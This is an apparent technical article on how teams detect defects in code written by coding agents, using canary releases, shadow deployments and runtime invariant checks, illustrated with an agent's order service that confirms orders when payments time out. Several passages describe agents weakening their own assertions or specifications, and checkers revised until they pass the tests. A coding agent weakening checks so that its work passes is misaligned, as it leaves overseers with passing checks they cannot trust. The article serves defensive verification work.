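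If there is no difference, the score's expected value after the next failure equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with £1 and can't borrow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, however long the game lasts. So a team that stops the canary when the score reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, even if it checks after every failure. In Google's worked case, where a 5% canary produces almost all the failures, two failures from the canary and none from the control already give a score of (1/3)/0.05² = 133.

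At Netflix's scale, such tests can be very fast. Lindon and Malek describe a bug affecting about 60% of devices, which the test detected in less than a second from a drop in successful video starts. Lindon and colleagues report that their test detected a similar fault in 11 seconds, and a smaller increase in the delay before a video starts in 65 seconds. They estimate that the earlier method would have needed at least 30 minutes. The researchers chose these cases to demonstrate their methods, and the two playback failures were severe. The cases show how quickly a canary can catch a severe defect when there is plenty of traffic, but not what share of defects it catches.

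Two versions can have the same average start delay while one makes a few customers wait far longer. Netflix's engineers regard such waits as a severe fault even if they are infrequent, so Lindon and colleagues compare the whole distribution of delays in the two versions. In the release whose fault was detected in 65 seconds, the median delay had risen by somewhere between 11 and 255 milliseconds.

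A sequential test lets a team check results repeatedly, but it needs stronger evidence at each check than a test run only once, which makes it slower. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* shortens Netflix's canary tests by adjusting statistically for other information about the devices. In *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework*, Schultzberg and Ankargren advise choosing a method partly by whether the company's data systems deliver results continuously or in batches. Sequential methods also work for other unwelcome events, and *Anytime-Valid A/B Testing of Counting Processes* applies them to crashes and calls to customer support.

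Deciding that a release is good takes more data than deciding that it is bad. No finite canary can prove that two versions behave identically, so the team has to choose a tolerance, a difference small enough to ignore. For response times, Lindon and colleagues give a formula for the number of requests each version needs in a test with one planned look:

*n* = 2 ln(4/α) / *r*²

Here 1 − α is the confidence required and *r* is half the tolerance. Suppose the shop wants 99% confidence that the share of orders taking longer than any given time, such as two seconds, differs by no more than one percentage point between the versions. Each version then needs about 479,000 requests. A 1% canary takes 13 hours to receive that many, and a sequential test would take longer. Even this tolerance is a hundred times too loose to rule out a slowdown that affects 1 order in 10,000.

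### Rare failures

A canary can reveal only failures that occur while it runs. A 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once takes about 3/*p* requests, where *p* is the share of requests that the defect affects. The test suite would have needed about 30,000 orders for that chance of a ledger timeout. A failure that affects 1 request in 1,000,000 takes about 3 million requests. The order service receives that many in 50 minutes, but its 1% canary needs about 3.5 days. A 10% canary would need about 8 hours, but would expose ten times as many customers per hour to the new version.

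The failure may occur during the canary release without anyone recognising it. During those 3 million requests, the old order code would produce about 300 ordinary timeout errors, and chance could easily raise or lower that number by 17. The team would not notice three extra failures of a new kind unless it counted each kind of error separately. In *Gandalf*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) describe how Microsoft does this in Azure, its cloud service. The system, also called Gandalf, removes details such as machine names from error messages, groups similar messages and treats each group as a separate kind of fault. It groups errors by message because one general error code could cover several unrelated problems.

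The formula also assumes that every request is equally likely to trigger the defect. Many defects depend on particular circumstances, such as a customer using an unusual feature, and ten times as many ordinary requests may not expose them. The Azure engineers describe one fault that they detected more than 32 hours after the deployment that caused it. Gandalf therefore runs two analyses. The first covers the hour before and after a deployment and produces a decision in about 5 minutes. The second covers 30 days of data and takes about 3 hours to produce a decision, which it can revise as faults accumulate.

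### When agents release many times a day

Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can contaminate each other's results and make it harder for engineers to keep track of the system's state, especially in an emergency. Doubling the number of releases per day therefore halves the time available for each canary, which limits the evidence it can provide. Google's chapter gives 20 releases a day as an example of a pace that requires much shorter canaries. A team whose agents finish changes around the clock could easily have more.

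The table assumes that the order service runs its 1% canaries back to back. The last column gives the highest failure rate consistent, at 95% confidence, with a canary that had no failures.

| Releases a day | Time for each canary | Canary requests | Failure rates excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 hours | 864,000 | Above 1 in 288,000 |
| 20 | 72 minutes | 43,200 | Above 1 in 14,400 |
| 60 | 24 minutes | 14,400 | Above 1 in 4,800 |
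| 288 | 5 minutes | 3,000 | Above 1 in 1,000 |

At 60 releases a day, a canary with no errors can't rule out a defect as common as the missing payments, which affect 1 order in 10,000. Even if a check detected every missing payment, about 24% of the 24-minute canaries would contain none. This calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes the first stage lasts the whole 24 minutes, which leaves no time to widen the release gradually.

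Teams that release more often get more false alarms. If each canary compares 12 unrelated metrics, and each comparison has a 1% false alarm rate, about 11% of harmless releases fail. That is roughly one every two weeks for a team that releases once each working day, but seven a day for a team that releases 60 times a day. Frequent false alarms also lead people to override real ones. Davidovič and Beyer report that users of Google's service have disregarded a failed canary and released a broken version. At Azure, Gandalf stopped one team's release, but the team's past experience suggested that the faults were unrelated to its change, so it asked to continue. Gandalf stopped the release again at the next stage, and the team then found that its change had caused the faults.

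The team can recover the lost evidence by combining changes. If it puts ten changes in each release, it has six releases a day, and each canary can run for four hours and receive 144,000 requests. A canary without failures then excludes failure rates above about 1 in 48,000. If the canary fails, however, any of the ten changes may be responsible. Finding the defective one by repeatedly splitting the batch in half can take up to four more canaries. If 2% of changes contain a defect that the canary can detect, about 18% of batches fail, or roughly one a day, and each failed batch holds up nine other changes, most of them sound. Google recommends small releases partly because they take less effort to roll back.

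The team could instead run ten canaries in parallel, each with its own 1% of traffic. Every change then gets four hours of evidence, but 10% of customers use unproven code at any time. The canaries also don't test how the changes work together, since no customer receives two of them at once. This matters especially for agent-written code, because the agents that Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues tested often built features that worked separately but failed in combination. Ten changes form 45 pairs. If the team assigned customers to each canary independently, so that some received two changes, any given pair would run together on only one request in 10,000, or 1,440 requests in four hours.

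A company can manage overlapping releases with enough tooling, as Microsoft did with Gandalf, the system that monitors Azure deployments. When Li and colleagues described Gandalf, Azure had more than 300 deployments a day, and about 45% of its clusters (groups of machines) received several in one day. To tell deployments apart, Gandalf uses the fact that each one reaches different machines at different times. It counts each fault as a vote to blame every component the machine received beforehand, and as a veto against blaming any component that arrived afterwards. Gandalf adds up the votes across machines, giving more weight to recent deployments, and checks whether the fault is concentrated on machines that received the suspected deployment. A classifier trained on past cases then decides whether the damage is serious enough to stop the deployment.

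Gandalf did well despite the noise in these systems. For software on the machines that run customers' programs, it caught 155 critical failures, and 92.4% of its alarms were correct. Li and colleagues also report that it caught 100% of bad deployments, meaning that none caused a high-impact outage. Under that definition, a defect that corrupts a few records without causing an outage wouldn't count as a miss.

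For the services that manage the cloud, the Gandalf paper reports that 94.9% of alarms were correct and that Gandalf caught 99.8% of the faults. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's counts. Gandalf raised 39 alarms, of which 2 were false, and missed 2 real faults, so it caught 37 of 39 faults, or 94.9%. The 99.8% looks more like the share of all decisions, more than 1,200 in total, that weren't misses. Gandalf missed one fault where the logs were incomplete and another where the faulty component reported a general timeout instead of a specific error. The agent's order code gives such a system even less information, because it reports nothing.

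### The order service as a canary

The agent's version of the order service does better in a canary than the version it would replace. With 1% of the traffic, it handles 36,000 requests in an hour and returns no errors. The old version handles about 3.56 million and returns about 356 errors, all from ledger timeouts. Response times are the same, since an order that times out takes just as long in either version. Google's service would check whether the canary is "meaningfully worse", and on these metrics it isn't, so the release passes. Each wider stage gives the same result, while payments go missing more often.

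A test for a difference in either direction would eventually detect the fall in errors. If the canary gets 1% of traffic and every failure comes from the control, Lindon and Malek's score reaches 20 only after 984 failures, which takes about 2.8 hours. With an even traffic split, it would reach 20 after eight failures, in under three minutes. In both cases, an automated rule that treats fewer errors as an improvement would still approve the release.

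A shared library for calls to the ledger would record timeouts in 1 request out of 10,000 in both versions, so its counts would look the same for the canary and the control. The counts would still be useful, because orders in the canary time out at the ledger but none of them fail, which is suspicious. To notice this, someone would have to think of comparing the canary's ledger timeouts with its failed orders.

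The canary works well once the team compares the right outcome, the number of confirmed orders without a payment in the ledger. To count these by version, the team must record which version handled each order and match the orders with ledger entries. The old version never confirms an order without a payment, so the control's count stays at zero. The first missing payment in the canary then raises the score from 1 to (1/2)/0.01 = 50, well above the threshold of 20. This first missing payment occurs on average about 17 minutes after the canary starts, and the team can then roll back with one payment to recover.

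## Shadow deployments: running new code on copied traffic

A canary can reveal a defect only by exposing some customers to it. A shadow deployment avoids this by sending the new version copies of live requests while the old version keeps answering customers. Nobody receives the new version's answers, so the team can copy all of the traffic instead of risking 1% of it.

A shadow deployment of the order service receives 1,000 requests a second, compared with 10 for a canary. If agents produce 60 releases a day and each gets a 24-minute shadow run without a mismatch, the team can exclude defects that change more than about 1 answer in 480,000, compared with 1 in 4,800 for the canary. However, shadowing requires roughly as many extra machines as the service already uses, and Google notes that copying traffic is often more complicated to set up than a canary.

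### How the comparison works

A proxy, a program that sits between the customers and the service, can copy the traffic. It passes each request to the old version, returns that version's answer to the customer, and sends a copy to the new version. If the team discards the new version's answers, it learns only whether the new code crashes, returns error codes or runs slowly. Comparing them with the old version's answers also exposes wrong answers that arrive with a success code. If the new code charges £21 for two £10 books, its error rate and response time look normal, but the first comparison shows that its total differs from the old version's £20.

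A program pairs the two versions' answers to each request and compares them field by field. Some fields may differ even when both versions are correct. Each version may add the current time or a random order number, and another customer may buy a copy of the same book between the two requests. The team can ignore such fields, but then it won't notice a real defect in them. Giving both versions the same time and random numbers is safer, where the code allows it.

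Twitter automated this step in a tool called Diffy, which it open-sourced in September 2015. According to slides about Diffy, the need arose in 2014, when Twitter's engineers wanted to know whether a new small service behaved like the large program it replaced. Twitter's *Diffy* (2015) explains that the tool sends every request to three running copies of the service. The candidate runs the new code, while the primary and the secondary run the old code. Differences between the primary and the secondary must come from chance, so they show how much the candidate would differ from the primary if nothing were wrong.

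Diffy counts how often each kind of difference occurs across all requests, because checking each request separately would raise false alarms. Suppose each answer contains a random true-or-false value. The two old copies, the primary and the secondary, agree on half of the requests, and the candidate disagrees with them on half of those, so separate checks would raise a false alarm on 25% of requests. The candidate and the primary disagree about the value half the time, but so do the primary and the secondary, so Diffy ignores the difference.

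This method removes noise, but makes rare defects in noisy fields hard to find. Suppose the shop's answers include the remaining stock, and two copies of the old code return different stock numbers on 1% of requests. A defect that corrupts the number on 1 request in 10,000 raises that rate to about 1.01%. The team needs about 15.6 million requests, or 4.3 hours of the shop's full traffic, to detect the increase reliably, according to the standard formula for comparing two proportions. In a field that never differs by chance, the same defect would show up after about ten seconds.

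GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, built the comparison into the program itself with a library called Scientist (InfoQ, 2016). A programmer wraps the old and new code in an "experiment", and the library runs both in random order, compares the results and always returns the old code's result. According to GitHub's *Scientist*, the library also records errors in the new code without passing them on to the user, and it counts the same error from both versions as a match. Running both versions takes extra time, so GitHub recommends introducing experiments slowly and ending them once the team is confident enough.

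GitHub's *Move Fast and Fix Things* describes one such experiment on the code that merges two lines of work in a project. The team began with 1% of requests. Most mismatches occurred when the old code timed out and the new code finished. The engineers welcomed this as a sign of better performance and excluded those cases. The remaining mismatches came from timestamps, because each version read the clock when it ran, and they disappeared once the engineers passed the same time to both. The team then spent four days comparing more merges and fixing the differences it found. Finally, it ran the experiment on every merge for 24 hours without a mismatch or a slow run.

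### Why writes are the hard part

A copied request to view a book is nearly harmless, but a copied payment may charge the customer twice. Google similarly warns that a billing system receiving artificial traffic might contact card providers, which would then charge real customers. A team can keep the traffic away from dangerous code, but then that code goes untested.

GitHub uses Scientist only for operations that read data, since new code that writes to the same database or clears a cache could change what users see. According to its documentation, Twitter's Diffy ignores POST, PUT and DELETE requests unless the user enables them. These requests normally create, replace or remove data. Customers usually place orders with POST requests, so Diffy would skip those orders by default.

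To include orders, the team can stub the writes by giving the shadow a stand-in ledger like the one in the tests. This is safe and takes little work, but it removes the real ledger's delays, rejections and timeouts from the comparison. Payments and other writes are often the most important operations, and the shadow runs only the code that leads up to them.

The team could instead redirect the writes to a separate ledger and database. These must start with the same data as production and receive the same later changes, or the shadow's answers will differ from production's for reasons unrelated to the new code. Suppose production gives an order the number 5001 and the shadow gives it 5007. When the customer cancels order 5001, the shadow receives a copied request to cancel an order it doesn't have.

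Comparing two versions of a program is easier when the program calculates a result in one step and applies it in another. GitHub could run both the old and new versions of its merge code because the code only creates a commit, a saved state of the project. A commit doesn't affect users until another step attaches it to a branch, so the new version's commits did no harm.

Reads can also interfere with each other through shared caches. If production looks up a customer's address and caches it, the copied request finds it there a moment later, so the new version seems faster than it would be alone. Google warns that this inflated cache hit rate invalidates the performance measurements. Running the two versions in random order spreads the benefit between them, but both still look faster than they are. A separate cache avoids the problem, although the team must let it fill up before measuring.

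### The old version as the reference

Each comparison works like a test whose expected output comes from the old version. This is especially useful when an agent writes both the code and its tests, because a misunderstanding that affects both doesn't change the old version's output. Customers also supply the inputs, including unusual ones that no programmer thought to test. GitHub points out that old bugs leave errors in stored data, and that tests rarely cover how the program handles those errors.

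This evidence is strongest for rewrites and migrations, where the new version should behave exactly like the old one. Diffy rests on the premise that two versions are equivalent if they give similar answers to a large and diverse enough set of requests. Teams can easily measure the size of that set but not its diversity. Even if the two versions match on millions of orders copied during a week in March, they haven't been tested on the Christmas rush or year-end accounts.

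Shadow deployments provide only weak evidence that new features are correct. If an agent adds gift vouchers to the shop, the old version can't produce a correct result for an order with a voucher, and copied traffic won't contain such orders because customers can't use vouchers yet. The shadow can still show that the change didn't affect ordinary orders, which is useful because agents often break existing behaviour while adding something new.

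Where the old code has a bug, its output is a wrong reference for the new code. In GitHub's merge experiment, the old code merged a file "successfully" with the conflict markers still in it. The old merge program returned the number of conflicts as its exit code when it finished, and zero meant a clean merge. But the shell that ran it kept only the remainder after division by 256. This file had exactly 768 conflicts, three times 256, so the shell reported zero. The experiment exposed two bugs in the old merge code that had gone unnoticed for years, as well as a missing step in the new code.

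Someone has to decide whether the old or new version is right each time they differ. An agent that edits the new code until the mismatches stop will reproduce the old bugs. The comparison also can't reveal a bug that both versions share.

### Rewrites by coding agents

The port of Ladybird's JavaScript engine is a well-documented case of running old and new code side by side. Ladybird is an independent web browser, and its founder, Andreas Kling, used two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to translate part of the engine from C++ to Rust. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes how hundreds of small prompts produced about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks. The translated part reads a JavaScript program, builds a tree of its structure and turns the tree into bytecode, the instructions that the rest of the engine executes.

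Kling compared these intermediate results instead of what web pages looked like. He required both versions to produce identical trees and byte-for-byte identical bytecode. They did on 52,898 tests from test262, the standard test suite for JavaScript, and on 12,461 of Ladybird's own tests. He also browsed the web with both versions running at once and checked that their output matched for every script. The scripts came from a developer's browsing, not copied customer traffic, and Kling doesn't say how many there were.

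Code like this suits the method unusually well. The same script should always produce the same bytecode, so there are no random differences to filter out, and translating a script has no side effects such as charging a customer's card. Identical bytecode is also stronger evidence than identical web pages, because the rest of the engine then receives exactly the same instructions. However, the Rust code had to imitate details of the C++ code, such as how it assigned temporary storage, purely to keep the outputs identical, and Kling left the clean-up for later.

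In its February 2026 report, Ladybird announced that the Rust version was on by default, with settings to switch back or run both versions together. A month later, according to its March report, the project deleted the C++ version, about 20,000 lines, and began removing code that existed only for compatibility. After that, developers could no longer compare new changes with the old code inside the browser. The March report doesn't attribute any bugs to the port, but it is a summary of the month's work, not a full list of defects.

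A rewrite at the security company Reco is closer to a true shadow deployment. The company used JSONata, a language for querying and transforming data, to check billions of events against its detection rules. Barak (2026), in *We Rewrote JSONata with AI in a Day, Saved $500K/Year*, reports that an agent wrote a 13,000-line replacement in seven hours. It passed 1,778 test cases, most or all of them from the original project's suite. The team then ran it in shadow mode in a pre-production environment. The new code evaluated everything, but the system still used the old code's results, and engineers received an alert when the two differed.

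The shadow run exposed edge cases that the passing tests had missed. The team fixed them and switched to the new code after three days without a mismatch. The comparison also revealed cases where the old code violated the JSONata specification. Barak reports no failures after the switch, but he published his account soon afterwards.

The monitoring company Datadog ran its comparison for longer. Its engineers used Claude and Cursor, an AI code editor, to rewrite the storage layer of a service that decides where to send customers' data. Wakim's *How we migrated a live routing system using AI-assisted refactoring* describes how two independent copies of the service handled the same requests while a separate program compared their routing answers every 30 seconds for weeks. Wakim says the switch went ahead without incident. The agents' database queries returned correct results but made far more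 trips to the database than necessary, so engineers rewrote them by hand. Comparing answers wouldn't have been enough to judge those queries.

The much larger port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, relied on tests instead of a live comparison. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated 535,496 lines from Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun. Claude reviewers compared the Rust source with the Zig source, and the finished port had to pass Bun's existing test suite, which made about 1.39 million checks on Linux. Sumner reports that the team did not skip or delete any tests.

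He also lists 19 known regressions from the port, all fixed by the time he wrote in July. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, the code that registered a file for automatic reloading sat inside a debugging check. Zig always ran it, but Rust removed the check from release builds, so reloading broke there for some projects but still worked in debug builds. In another, Bun had ignored an extra byte at the end of some text files, but the port crashed on it. A temporary value left in the port also cut the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that some projects exceeded.

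Running release builds side by side on real projects could have caught all three, if the projects were large enough and included the right files. But the team ported Bun partly to get rid of memory bugs, so it didn't want the two versions to match exactly. Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes. Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on Bun, describes a script that ran on both versions and reproduced a memory leak in the old one. A comparison that treated the old version as correct would have flagged such fixes as mismatches.

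Claude Code began using the Rust version in June, and Sumner writes that hardly anyone noticed. The first stable release came on 20 August, according to *Bun 1.4* (2026). Two weeks later, the next update, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), fixed 202 issues across the whole product, so that number is not a count of porting mistakes.

### The order service in shadow

The agent's change to the order service seems ideal for a shadow deployment because the old version already handles timeouts correctly. Suppose the team copies every order to the new version and gives it a stub ledger that always accepts the payment. Comparing the two versions' outputs would quickly expose a wrong total, a missing field or a crash. The stub could also record each payment the new version tries to write, and the team could check the amounts against the real ledger.

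The shadow would not reveal the missing payments. The stub never times out, so the faulty `except` branch never runs, just as it never ran in the tests. The comparison would produce about 8,640 mismatches a day, because production returns an error whenever the real ledger times out, while the shadow confirms the same order. But a correct new version would produce the same mismatches, since its stub wouldn't time out either. If the team followed Diffy's design and ran the old code with the same stub, that copy's responses would differ from production's just as often, and the team would dismiss the difference as noise. A rule like GitHub's, which excluded cases where the old code timed out, would remove these mismatches before anyone saw them.

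The result depends on which ledger the shadow uses. The table shows how many answers per 10,000 orders differ from production's.

| Ledger used by the shadow | Copy of the old code | Agent's code |
|---|---|---|
| Stub that always accepts | 1 | 1 |
| Separate ledger with its own timeouts, equally frequent | 2 | 1 |
| Stub that repeats production's timeouts | 0 | 1 |

When the old code runs as a shadow with its own ledger, its results differ from production's whenever either ledger times out. The agent's code confirms orders even when its own ledger times out, so its results differ only when production's ledger does. It therefore seems to match production better than the old code does. The team would find the defect only by comparing the shadow's confirmed orders with the entries in its ledger.

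The stub that repeats production's timeouts makes the defect visible in the answers. The shadow waits for the real ledger's response to an order, and its stub then does the same thing, including timing out. The old code now matches production every time, and the agent's code produces a mismatch after about ten seconds on average, with no customer affected. Somebody has to build this stub and think to include timeouts, and it works only while the new code calls the ledger the same way the old code does. The engineers also have to interpret the mismatch correctly, because it shows an error from the old version and a confirmed order from the new one, much like the timeouts that GitHub's engineers had good reason to welcome.

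## Runtime assertions and invariant checks

A team that runs a canary or a shadow deployment judges new code by comparing it with old code. The team can instead write down a condition that must always hold and have a program check it on live data. In the order service, for example, every confirmed order must have exactly one entry in the ledger. Such a check doesn't need an old version, so it works for new features and can expose a bug that the old and new versions share.

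Runtime invariant checks are aimed at silent failures, which are common. Lou, Jing and Huang (2022), in *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems*, sampled bug reports from nine widely used distributed systems, including the databases MongoDB and Cassandra. Silent failures made up 39% of failures on average, ranging from 20% to 57% across the systems. The sample contains only failures that somebody noticed and reported, so the true share may be higher. In 73% of the 109 silent failures they studied in detail, the project already had a test for the behaviour that failed. The tests typically tried one example under ordinary conditions, while the failure needed particular timing, an unusual setting or a crashed machine.

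### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

An assertion is a statement in a program that a condition is true at that point. If the condition is false, the program raises an error instead of continuing.

A precondition must hold when a function starts. This one prevents the shop from refunding more than the customer paid:

```python
def refund(order, amount):
    assert 0 < amount <= order.amount_paid
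    payments.send(order.customer, amount)
```

A postcondition must hold when a function finishes. Adding one to the agent's order code makes the silent failure visible:

```python
def place_order(order):
    try:
        ledger.write(order.payment)
    except LedgerTimeout:
        pass
    assert ledger.count_entries(order.id) == 1
    return success("Order confirmed")
```

Programmers call a function's preconditions and postconditions its contract. If the write to the ledger times out, the ledger has no entry, so the assertion fails and the customer sees an error, as with the old code. The drawback is that every order needs a second call to the ledger.

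An invariant must hold for as long as the system runs, whichever function ran last:

```python
for order in orders.confirmed():
    assert ledger.count_entries(order.id) == 1
```

The postcondition checks each order once, when the customer places it. If a clean-up job deletes the ledger entry a week later, only a later run of the invariant check can detect the loss. In 40% of the failures that Lou and colleagues studied, the system met a guarantee at first and violated it later. In one case, a file system correctly stored the copies of a data block on different racks of machines, but after some machines failed, all the copies ended up on the same rack.

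The assertions programmers usually write are too weak to catch silent failures, because most only check a function's inputs. In 51% of cases, the faulty function already contained a simple check of this kind, but Lou and colleagues estimate that better checks of this kind could have caught only 9% of the failures. In the shop, a payment that never reaches the ledger can still have a valid amount and valid customer details.

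### Checks inside and outside the program

An assertion can stop a wrong result before it reaches the customer. However, an agent that edits a function can edit its assertions in the same change, and an exception handler elsewhere in the program may suppress the error. Assertions may also not run. Python skips `assert` statements when started with the `-O` option, and teams often turn assertions off in released software for speed and stability.

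A separate checker reads the system's data or event log and can compare different parts of the system. Another team can own the checker, and an agent working on the order service doesn't need permission to change it. However, it usually finds a bad order only after the customer has received a confirmation. Lou and colleagues found that the state of a single component was enough to reveal 74% of the failures, so simple local checks could catch many of them. The shop's invariant is one of the harder cases because orders and payments are in different systems.

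*Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, by Brooker and Desai, describes PObserve, a separate checker used at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. AWS engineers specify how a system should behave using P, a language that models the system as communicating state machines. They originally used these specifications to find design mistakes. Since 2023, PObserve has let them check the finished software's logs against the same specifications, both in testing and in production.

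According to AWS's *PObserve* documentation, a parser turns the logs into time-stamped events. The tool then sorts the events from all machines into one stream and passes each specification the events it covers. For the shop, the events would be "order confirmed" and "payment recorded", and the specification would require one payment for each order. The agent's `except` branch logs nothing, but the check would still work because the ledger's log would lack the payment. It would stop working if the order service no longer logged its confirmations. Brooker and Desai don't say how many production defects PObserve has found, so their account is better evidence that the method is practical than that it is effective.

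A checker can also sit between services. The monitor in *SafePar* (2026) runs in a sidecar, a proxy next to each service that handles all its incoming and outgoing traffic. A monitor there can block a message without changes to the service's code, but it has no access to data that the service never sends.

### Stopping, sampling and waiting

When a check fails, the program can shut down, reject the request, or continue and report the problem. MongoDB runs many of its invariant checks in released versions and shuts down if one fails. Some users' databases crashed this way after upgrades, but the developers preferred fixing the underlying bugs to turning the checks off. MongoDB also had the lowest share of silent failures in Lou and colleagues' sample, at 20%, though it is only one system and may differ from the others in many ways.

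Shutting down makes sense for a database, where a corrupted record can spread to copies and backups, but it would be too drastic for the order service. If a timeout occurred every ten seconds and each restart took 30 seconds, an average of three copies of the service would be down at any moment, and each crash would interrupt other customers' orders. Rejecting the affected order means one customer has to try again. If the service only reports the failure, customers notice nothing, but the shop loses track of another payment every ten seconds until somebody acts.

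The checker could also try to repair the data, which is riskier. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes an AI assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs. An automatic audit corrected the schedule whenever it differed from a master list. A bug in the audit created duplicate entries three times, and Wu then restricted the audit to reporting. In the shop, an automatic repair could record a payment twice if the original entry was merely late.

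Late entries also cause false alarms if the check runs too soon. Suppose 0.1% of ledger entries take more than five seconds to appear, but all of these late entries appear within a minute. A check after five seconds would raise one false alarm every second and one true alarm every ten seconds, while a check after a minute would raise only the true alarms. Oathkeeper, a checker that Lou and colleagues built, handles delays by checking a violated rule again shortly afterwards.

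To save work, the team can check a sample of orders or compare all the records in bulk once an hour, a form of reconciliation. The table shows the effect on the order service.

| Method | Average time to first alert on a 1% canary | Missing payments by then | Average time to first alert at full traffic | Missing payments by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every order after one minute | 18 minutes | 1 | 70 seconds | 7 |
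| Check 1% of orders after one minute | 28 hours | 100 | 18 minutes | 106 |
| Reconcile all orders hourly | About an hour | About 4 | Up to an hour | Up to 360 |

Checking every order requires 1,000 ledger lookups a second at full traffic, which could slow the ledger and cause more timeouts. An hourly comparison can run on a copy of the data and lists every missing payment. Sampling 1% of orders reveals that a defect exists but identifies only about 1% of the affected orders. The team must also sample by order number, so that it looks up the same orders in both systems. If it chose 1% of orders and 1% of ledger entries independently, most of the chosen orders would appear to lack a payment.

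Comparing only totals takes even less computation, but errors can cancel out. If one order has no ledger entry and another has two, the total number of entries is still correct.

### Where the conditions come from

Many of the conditions to check at runtime are already written down. In 87% of the cases that Lou and colleagues studied, the system violated a guarantee in its documentation, its description of a function or its settings. But these guarantees were written for people to read, and no program could check them. AWS keeps the specification of ShardStore, part of its S3 storage service, alongside the code, and its engineers review changes to both together, which keeps the specification up to date. If an agent proposes both changes, however, the reviewer has to make sure that the agent hasn't weakened the specification to suit the code.

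Past incidents are another source of rules to check at runtime. After developers fix a bug and write a test for it, Oathkeeper runs that test on the software from before and after the fix. It searches the record of each run for simple patterns, such as "every A is followed by B". It keeps the patterns that hold after the fix but not before, and discards any that fail in the project's other tests. One bug in ZooKeeper, which other programs use to coordinate their work, left temporary records in place after the client that created them had disconnected. The rules Oathkeeper derived from this bug also detected a different bug with the same symptom, which users reported nine months later.

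Lou and colleagues tested Oathkeeper on seven later failures, chosen because they resembled earlier ones. It detected six, after an average of 0.91 seconds, and reduced the systems' throughput by 1.27%. They expect it to do worse on unfamiliar failures. Oathkeeper also produces false rules. It derived 1,209 rules for HDFS, the file system in the study, and 66% of them applied during a trial. About 9% of those, or roughly 70 rules, raised false alarms, and somebody would have to find and remove them.

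Wu found that checks written by people and an AI agent after incidents were better at stopping repeats than at catching new kinds of problem. Of 15 incidents, the existing checks would have prevented none and given partial warning of two. The checks added afterwards would largely have blocked a repeat of 13. In 12 of the 15 cases, nobody had previously thought of checking for that kind of problem.

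Other tools infer conditions from how the program normally behaves. This approach goes back to Daikon, which records the values of a program's variables as it runs and reports the relationships that always held. For example, it might find that a position in a list was always smaller than the list's length. Daikon needs no specification, but Lou and colleagues consider such conditions too low-level to capture a large system's guarantees to its users.

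Inference can also record a bug as normal behaviour. Suppose a team runs such a tool on the agent's version of the order service, and the tool keeps only conditions that hold for every order. A run of 30,000 orders will very probably include a ledger timeout, which leaves a confirmed order without a ledger entry. The tool then discards the correct condition, that every confirmed order has a ledger entry, and keeps the condition that `place_order` always returns success. When somebody fixes the code so that timeouts produce errors again, the inferred check reports those errors as violations.

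A run of 500 orders would probably contain no timeout, so the tool would keep the correct condition. But it would also keep many conditions that were true only by coincidence, such as no order containing more than 20 books. The team could instead accept conditions that hold for at least 99.9% of orders. The tool would then keep the ledger condition, but someone would have to decide whether the rare exceptions were defects or, say, free orders that need no payment.

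### Checks written by language models

Language models can write checks that are closer to what the programmer intended. *FlyCatcher* (Souza, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that gives a model an existing test and asks it to write a checker for the same behaviour on any input. Each checker tracks what the system should contain and compares that with what it does contain. For example, one ZooKeeper test asserted that a function returns an empty list for a record with no children, so it couldn't detect a planted bug that made the function always return an empty list. The checker counted the children as the program added and removed them, so it caught the bug after the first addition.

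Souza and colleagues applied the tool to 400 tests from four systems. With Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, it produced 334 checkers, of which the researchers counted 300 as correct. They counted a checker as correct if it raised no alarm while the project's full test suite ran. This shows that the checker agrees with the current code on those inputs, but not that the code is right.

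The checkers found few errors that the tests had missed. The researchers planted errors in ZooKeeper, and 1,822 of them caused no failures in the selected tests that ran them. When the researchers reran those tests with 80 checkers, the checkers caught 26 of these errors. The researchers examined 30 of the missed errors and found that 18 were harmless changes and the other 12 had no effect in the test runs. If that small sample is typical, the checkers caught about 3.5% of the errors that mattered. Live traffic would probably trigger more of these errors. The checkers caught 5.2 times as many errors as those from an older tool, T2C, but the researchers ran T2C's checkers only on the 26 errors that their own had caught.

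T2C derives its checkers by analysing the program, without a language model. In *Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures*, Lou, Parikesit and colleagues (2025) report that it detected 15 of 20 real failures they reproduced. This is encouraging, but it can't be compared with FlyCatcher's result, because FlyCatcher was tested on small planted errors rather than real failures that users noticed.

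Running FlyCatcher's checkers slowed the systems by 2.7% to 40.3%. In a trial on ZooKeeper with simulated network faults, 169 of 5.5 million calls to the checkers raised a false alarm. At that rate, the order service would get about 2,650 false alarms a day if it made one such call per order.

For agent-written code, FlyCatcher's method of selecting checkers is a more serious problem. It rejects any checker that fails on the existing tests and has the model revise it until all the tests pass. Only 48 checkers passed without this feedback, compared with 334 with it. A checker that correctly detects a bug already in the code would also fail, and the model would have to weaken it. If the agent has written a test asserting that a ledger timeout leads to "Order confirmed", a checker derived from that test could enforce the defect in production. The tool would still reject checkers that conflict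 with the tests, even though a newer model might write better ones.

### Checks that cannot fail

A check can also pass because it tests nothing. Such a vacuous check looks exactly like a working check on a healthy system. In the AI assistant that Wu studied, 67 checks had been passing for months without running any code.

The assistant has been in use since March 2026. By June, it had 4,286 unit tests, and a daily audit ran 827 checks on 90 invariants. The audit program read each check's code from a field in a settings file. For 67 checks, the code was in a field with a different name, so the program ran `exec("")` instead. This executes empty Python code, which never raises an error, so the program recorded a pass. The fault affected 21 invariants, almost a quarter of the number in place in June.

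Wu required somebody to test every new check by breaking the system in the way the check should detect, confirming that the check failed, and then reverting the change. One new invariant kept passing even when the system was broken, and the investigation uncovered the 67 empty checks, which the tests and the audit had both missed.

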